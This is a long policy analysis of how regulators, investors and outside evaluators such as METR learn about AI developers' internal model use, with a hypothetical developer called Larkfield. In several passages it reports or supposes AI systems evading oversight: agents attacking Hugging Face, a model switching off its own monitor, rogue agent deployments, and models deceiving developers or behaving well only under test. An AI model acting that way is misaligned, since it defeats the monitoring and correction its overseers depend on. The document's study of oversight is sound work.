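| Deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Regular | At market release, with updates after material changes |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
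| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53 requires "large" frontier developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). This requirement covers only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

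The word "any" gives the developer a lot of discretion, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law does require the company to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses internal use, and to follow it. But if the framework calls for an assessment only after a large jump in capability, the company could produce very few summaries.

Only state staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The state may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but the clause allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. An official who received an alarming summary would therefore have no instructions in the law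 about what to do next.

The public gets the framework, which describes procedures, and a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not require a transparency report.

Developers must also report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
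2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A thief could therefore copy an unreleased model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

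OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so probably only the fourth category could apply. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because the company was testing the agents' ability to hack, not trying to make them deceive it. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

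SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which would be 0.005% of annual revenue for Larkfield, the invented developer, if it made $20 billion a year.

### New York and Illinois

RAISE copies much of SB 53, but the amended text from the New York State Senate gives officials more power. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. It must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies and write rules that require further reporting or publication.

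Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which will show who is subject to the law but not which models they have. RAISE also keeps internal-use reports out of public records, but the exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422.

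Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. Developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports to both the agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law as the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These developers must also publish the audit results, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

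These audits will test compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. If Larkfield promises in its framework to monitor every internal session, an auditor can check whether it does. But Larkfield could pass the audit with a poor monitor if it hasn't promised to measure how much the monitor misses. The audits are still a significant improvement on SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't directly require an outside evaluation.

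### What Europe asks about a model's uses

Unlike the state laws, the EU's Code requires signatories to tell the European AI Office how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as one of several that bear on internal use. An honest answer would show officials which unreleased models had helped to build a new one, and what the new one was already doing inside the company.

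This information usually comes late because developers provide it in a Model Report, which is due when they place a model on the market. Before then, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for "systemic risk". That notice could reveal a model's existence before its release, but the Act's scope determines whether the requirement covers a model the company never intends to sell.

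Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine for Larkfield would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

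Officials could use these powers to learn far more about internal use than they would from a quarterly summary, if they know what to ask for. Before August 2026, they would have had little reason to request records of the internal-only model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had described it publicly as a pre-release model.

### Does the EU Act cover a model nobody sells?

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that companies use in-house. The attack on Hugging Face made the question more urgent. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned that companies can't assume these models are exempt.

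The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that people use. It covers companies that put a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. But frontier developers' main duties concern models, and the scope clause mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market.

Supporters of wider coverage rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers do something like this when they connect a model to their code and infrastructure for staff to use. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

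Opponents can point to the same recital, which excludes models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to offering a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This exception would cover a model that sorts Larkfield's expense claims. It is much harder to apply to a model that writes the training code for Larkfield's next product, since the product might not exist without the model. Opponents can also argue that a recital helps to interpret a law but can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

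The Act also exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a system enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that building commercial models is product development, not pure science. They read the second exemption as ending when staff start using the system for real work.

Geography could matter even more, because the definition of putting a system into service requires use in the EU, and a developer's staff may all be in San Francisco. A separate clause covers foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output, which might include software that an internal model wrote. But that clause applies to systems, so lawyers would still have to connect it to the duties for models.

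The argument for coverage is strongest when European staff use a model to build products for European customers, and much weaker for a research model that a few people use in California.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied the EU, California and New York rules, along with a proposed federal law, and found three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. SB 53 and RAISE call for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The duty to send summaries doesn't use that word, so the missing definition matters less.

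The revenue threshold may be a larger gap. A start-up that keeps all its models internal earns nothing from them, so it might never reach the $500 million in revenue at which it would have to send a summary. It would still have to report critical incidents.

Regulators also tend to assess a model at a single point in time, while developers keep changing it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may have decided that no single change was large enough to report. Quarterly reports help, but models can still improve a lot between them. At dprkay's 2026 rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain about 7 points between reports, nearly as much as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

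Regulators still depend on information from the companies themselves. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data or logs, and neither law provides a way to verify them. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that a company had a model worth examining. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. Illinois passed its law after their analysis. Its audits should reduce this dependence, though an auditor who checks compliance may not test a company's claims about what its models can do.

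### What a fuller report would contain

The state laws don't specify what a summary must include. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Delaney and colleagues therefore proposed a standard. A developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than any it has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes hidden goals harder to rule out.

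The developer would then check whether the new system undermines its existing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that internal use is acceptably safe. If it does, the developer should send the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise, it would still report every three months. If the 14 days had started when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, the update would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

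The report would consider both a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses or steals one. In each case, the developer would examine means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, this could include:

- means: the share of real engineering tasks it can complete, how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, and whether it can hide its reasoning
- motive: how it behaves when it appears to have an unmonitored chance to break the rules, and any odd behaviour that staff have seen, even if it did no harm
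- opportunity: the systems it can reach, and the results of deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about motive should matter most in the long run, but they are hard to establish because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

The proposal also asks developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. It asks them to pay attention to the wording of staff surveys, the choice of participants and how long people took to answer. METR would have found the survey of 16 Anthropic employees much easier to assess if Anthropic had reported it this way. Details about insider threats would go in a confidential annex.

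This would be far more informative than an unspecified summary, but the developer would still decide whether its safety case had failed. It could also generally report only on its riskiest internal model, so regulators might never get a complete list of its internal models. The proposed standard is based on how much risk internal use adds to the risk from publicly available AI, so if public models become more dangerous, a developer could run more dangerous models internally and still meet it.

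### What investors have to be told

Anthropic's stock market listing gives outsiders another source of information. Under US securities law, a company's listing documents must describe its business, its main risks and known trends that could affect its results. Once listed, the company must publish regular accounts and reports. These documents could describe the costs and legal risks of internal use, and could also mention an unreleased model as a future product.

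An outside accountant audits a company's annual accounts, so they are unusually reliable evidence about its spending. But research costs, like chip purchases, wouldn't show how much was spent on internal use and how much on training new models.

What else a listed company has to disclose depends largely on what is material to investors. US courts consider a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. Safety regulators also have to consider harm to people other than investors.

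Suppose Larkfield is worth $400 billion, and its internal model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If courts would make Larkfield pay only $10 billion, its own expected loss is $10 million a year, or 0.0025% of its value. Cancelling a harmless product that would have earned $8 billion would cost it 2% of its value. Investors might well care more about the cancelled product. But materiality isn't a fixed percentage, and a small chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company could also be material.

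Investors can sue if listing documents leave out a material fact that the law required. But to sue over an omission in later reports under the main anti-fraud rule, they generally have to show that it made something the company did say misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in a case involving Macquarie Infrastructure.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had continued to present security failures as a possibility after discovering one in its Google+ network. A publicly traded AI developer would risk a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape its controls when it knew that some already had.

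### One disabled monitor

Suppose that on 8 March 2027, Larkfield discovers that an unreleased model switched off its own monitor for an hour during ordinary coding work. Nobody was hurt, and no customer has used the model. Larkfield is listed on a US stock exchange, has staff in California, New York and Paris, and is large enough for all of these laws to apply.

| Regime | Who would find out | What the public would see |
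|---|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services by 23 March, if this is a critical incident | Probably an anonymous addition to the state's 2028 incident report |
| New York | The Department of Financial Services by 11 March, on the same condition, and any agency it tells | Probably an anonymous addition to the 2028 report |
| Illinois | The emergency agency and Attorney General by 11 March, if this is a critical incident there | Perhaps a finding in a published audit, from 2028 |
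| EU | The AI Office, perhaps only if Larkfield later sells the model in Europe | Probably nothing |
| US securities law | Investors, if the episode is material or Larkfield's silence makes its other statements misleading | The same filing that investors see |

Most of these entries depend on how Larkfield classifies the episode. Its safety team might conclude that the model deceived the company and that this increased the risk of a catastrophe, while its engineers might call the episode a software fault. If Larkfield accepts the engineers' view, the states may get no incident report, and the next quarterly summaries may not mention the episode. An Illinois auditor in 2028 could then be the first outsider with a reason to open the log.

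## Outside assessors working inside companies

A developer can let outsiders read its logs even if no law requires it. In 2026 several companies gave assessors access to unreleased models and to information about how staff used them, and a few assessors got desks and company laptops. These assessors could learn far more than someone who tests a model shortly before launch. But the companies chose the assessors and usually had some control over what they could publish.

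### Assessing a company instead of a model

An entity-based assessment examines a company's practices and all its models at a given time, rather than one model at release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI in this way, then combine the results into public reports on the whole industry.

This approach suits unreleased models because the assessment starts on a chosen date, whether or not a launch is near. METR's first assessment began on 16 February 2026, eight days before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview and seven weeks before the company announced it. Assessors can also examine a model's permissions, the monitor that watches it, and records of ordinary work. Those records help because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026),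 it is very difficult to ensure that the results of conventional tests tell us much outside the settings tested.

An entity-based assessment can go out of date quickly, because a company may give its staff a stronger model the day after the assessors finish. METR's first attempt was also narrower than the full definition, because the companies supplied their most capable internal models rather than every model in use. A weaker model with fewer safeguards could be more dangerous than the strongest one.

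### METR's pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of this pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the full chain of thought.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.
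3. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, but it didn't need their approval for the text.

METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months.

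The Hugging Face attack began less than two months after METR published the report on 19 May. The attack doesn't settle whether METR's forecast was right, because OpenAI itself had launched the agents involved, although nobody had authorised what they did together.

METR considered the access good enough to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. But it still relied on the companies for some facts. For example, METR thought monitors that read a model's reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies said they didn't intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. The report also drew on a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal monitoring.

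### What the terms kept out of the report

METR disclosed the main weaknesses of the arrangement in a footnote. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of any non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where.

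METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, and it biases a report only if equally weak flattering claims stay in. METR doesn't explain whether it left those out too.

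METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for competitors to take part, but a regulator would want to know which company had the worst monitoring. Without comparisons, readers can't tell whether a weakness exists at all four companies or mainly at one. The companies also feel less pressure to match the one with the best safeguards.

### Why silent withdrawal matters

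Suppose an assessor tests the monitors at six companies by planting fake attacks. The monitors catch 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 30% of the attacks. The two companies with the lowest scores read their private reports and withdraw. The assessor then publishes an average of 81% and a worst result of 70%. Both figures are correct for the remaining four companies, but across all six, the average is 66% and the worst result is 30%. The worst result matters most in a report about losing control of AI, because one company's failure alone could cause serious harm.

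The assessor would know that the published picture was too favourable, but might be unable to warn anyone. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since this can reveal information by exclusion.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed in METR's pilot until the end, so the public report doesn't leave out whichever of the four did worst. But the list of participants wouldn't show whether a fifth company had started and silently withdrawn. The report also doesn't cover other developers, such as xAI.

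A developer's option to withdraw can influence a report even if no developer uses it. If Larkfield, the invented developer, can withdraw over one embarrassing fact, an assessor may leave that fact out to keep the rest of Larkfield's information. If every developer stays in, that might be because the assessor made enough concessions.

Repeating the exercise should make a company's withdrawal harder to hide. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, and readers would notice if one of the original four companies were missing. They still couldn't tell whether that company had refused to join or had left after seeing its results. The advocacy group secureainow used the pilot to argue in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory.

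### How readers learn about redactions

In a redaction statement, an assessor discloses how a company's power to remove information affected a report. In the pilot, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. This is reassuring about the conclusions, but a reader who sees no note can't tell whether a company removed nothing or removed something METR considered minor.

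OpenAI's terms that summer were stricter. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

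By October, METR had agreed on better terms with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of its autumn assessment of the company, includes the redaction statement. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

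Suppose an assessor concludes that Larkfield's monitor works well. If Larkfield redacted nothing, readers can examine all the evidence the assessor wanted to publish. If it redacted details that the conclusion doesn't depend on, readers can still follow the argument. But if the conclusion depends on redacted test results, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. That is still better than having only Larkfield's word, since an outside specialist has seen the results.

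METR uses the phrase "transparency on evidence" to mean publishing enough evidence for readers to judge a conclusion themselves. It acknowledged that its autumn assessment of Anthropic didn't meet this standard. A redaction statement can warn readers about missing evidence but can't replace it, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

### Evaluators, auditors and embedded evaluators

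An evaluator investigates a question, such as whether a model can hide its reasoning, and reports what it finds. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps its own promises, usually under a formal mandate that entitles the auditor to see certain records. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. "Embedded" refers only to this access, so someone embedded could do either job.

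METR is not an official auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had run only informal tests with AI companies and had no formal arrangements or guaranteed access. Its access has improved greatly since then, but still depends on companies agreeing to each project.

Reviewing a company's own safety argument also differs from making an independent assessment. After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR said it had taken many of the company's claims on trust and that a developer could game such a review. Embedded evaluators may be able to check such claims against internal records.

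### Anthropic's promise and the METR team

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

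Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern has some basis. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, although METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the details a company most wants to protect.

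On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

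This is much closer to Amodei's promise than the terms Anthropic had reportedly sought ten days earlier. The main gap is information about architecture, the subject that had worried the researchers OpenAI fired. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restricts this information because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

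METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of access. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but they see less. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

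OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their assignments, which thezvi sets out, vary widely.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run and sees samples of its records |
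| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing models' internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work is the most directly relevant to internal use. One claim Apollo will examine is that models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during use by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The public will learn nothing specific from Transluce's work about the models that the public can't examine itself.

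These agreements are useful, but they don't give assessors the employee-level access that Altman promised. As thezvi points out, the assessors can't access Slack, can speak only to certain staff, and aren't checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

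OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, which makes it easier to keep worried employees away from the assessors. On 14 October, METR had proposed interviewing staff privately. Privacy has mattered more at OpenAI since the October dismissals. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of the three people dismissed, says former colleagues now worry that their own phones will be searched. OpenAI disputes his account.

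### The White House accord's auditor

In the voluntary accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because of the word "or", a company could argue that it had fulfilled the pledge with either a full compliance audit or a six-week study of one set of tests.

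OpenAI has presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. That reading of the commitments is plausible given their wording, even though none of the four assessors is auditing OpenAI's compliance. The signatories' December promise to hire an external auditor by the end of the year is more specific, but what it adds will depend on the standard the auditors apply and how much they publish.

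### Money, free access and goodwill

Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Its first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, fits the independence condition poorly. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

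An assessment can still be useful when the company being assessed pays for it, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But auditors have established standards and legal duties, while Anthropic acknowledges that the rules for embedded evaluators' access, reporting and funding aren't settled.

METR works unpaid and has stronger financial independence. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, according to METR's *Featured Research*, it also uses the free model access it gets from developers for its own research and engineering. METR could probably afford to buy access to public models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that a company won't share.

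Suppose an assessor expects to do ten more assessments at Larkfield, and publishing a harsh claim would add a 5% chance of losing them all. On average, publishing the claim would lose the assessor half an assessment. The assessor would still publish evidence of a serious danger, but might drop a criticism that seemed less valuable than half an assessment. If it did this repeatedly, its report would be too favorable to Larkfield even if it included every major finding.

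METR published serious criticism of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, but left some minor unflattering claims out of the pilot report. It was open about leaving them out, which is a good reason to trust its main conclusions, though readers can't assess claims that METR never published.

The accord may give assessors more bargaining power, because companies now need credible assessors and few are experienced. But a company can still choose a less demanding one. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't replace them. Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator requires it to invite METR back.

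## One company's public and private accounts compared

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer publishes about its models with what it writes privately. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an exception, because the company wrote a public version and a private one, and METR read both. On 5 November, METR published a review of the report's section on automated research and a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The review and the assessment came from a project that began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and had different terms from theirs.

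### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment mainly in Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company uses them internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had no plan to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

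In the public version, Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor is relative to how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the phrase with the private version.

Anthropic has set a threshold at two, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so readers can't directly compare the August conclusion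 with February's.

| Account | Statement about the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Central estimate just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's review, November | The public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" |

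Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, privately estimates that AI makes its research 1.9 times as fast, and is 90% sure that the true factor is between 1.3 and 2.8. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 41% chance that the factor is above 2. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell that the chance was so high. Anthropic suspected that its own estimate was too high, so it may have put the chance below 41%, but it still mentioned the possibility in private.

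METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. METR also wrote, "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". The statement about understated acceleration quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* is more definite.

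An early warning is useful only if it comes before everyone is sure. If a company's estimates are accurate on average and it waits until its central estimate reaches 2, there is already about an even chance that it has passed the threshold. Still, "plausible" doesn't mean "probable", and METR didn't accuse Anthropic of missing an imminent catastrophe.

The two versions of the August report differed on other subjects too. Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment section and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude ranked among the most informative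 about the models' alignment. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. Claude is not independent of Anthropic, but readers of the public version at least learned that an important incident was missing.

### What METR could calculate from outside

In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers from the company's public claim that engineers were merging eight times as much code. METR used a standard economic formula called a Cobb–Douglas production function. If researchers used to spend a fraction *β* of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor *M*, their overall productivity rises by

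*M*^*β*.

With *β* = 50% and *M* = 8, productivity rises by a factor of 2.83. METR also tried a more general family of formulas, which gave 2.75 to 2.91, or 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. All these results are above 2, so the choice of formula seems to matter little.

The inputs matter much more. If coding took up only a quarter of researchers' time, as it did for the engineer at Larkfield, the same formula would give a gain of 1.68. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, *M* falls to 4, and the gain with *β* = 50% is 2. METR listed verbosity as one reason new code might not be equivalent to old code, and noted that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle such questions. Even with that data, the formula would estimate how productive researchers are, not how fast the models improve.

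### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

Extracts in Zvi's article show that METR had scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount agents had spent on them. It also had data on the efficiency of training methods, training compute, headcount, lines of code and spending on agents, as well as surveys of how much AI helped each team. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR considered the two employees who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration.

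METR conducted about 15 interviews. Their agreed scope was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data that it considered too sensitive. METR could check Anthropic's statements against a lot of internal evidence, but it depended on Anthropic to produce that evidence and, to some extent, to explain it. An assessor that conducts so few interviews can also miss people who disagree with the company's account.

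The data covered Models 2, 3 and 4, which the public has never used. According to The Indian Express, it also included a 2022 model that Anthropic never released and METR calls Unreleased 2022. An old model is useful for comparison because the growth rate depends on the starting point as well as the latest scores.

### How the estimate moves

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, the new rate is about 29, with an interval of 23 to 43.

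| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models without the newest internal ones | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models with the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

According to Zvi, the 1.7 figure comes from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. That isn't a big change given the uncertainty, and it means the main evidence against a single jump at Mythos is a set of scores that outsiders can't reproduce.

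Bot Mutiny lists two possible explanations from METR for why the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case comparing them with other developers' models could be misleading. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it mostly intact.

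The confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is if METR chose the right method. But when METR made different analysis choices, the result fell as low as 1.1, which would mean that progress had hardly accelerated. A reader who sees only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would wrongly think that METR had ruled this out.

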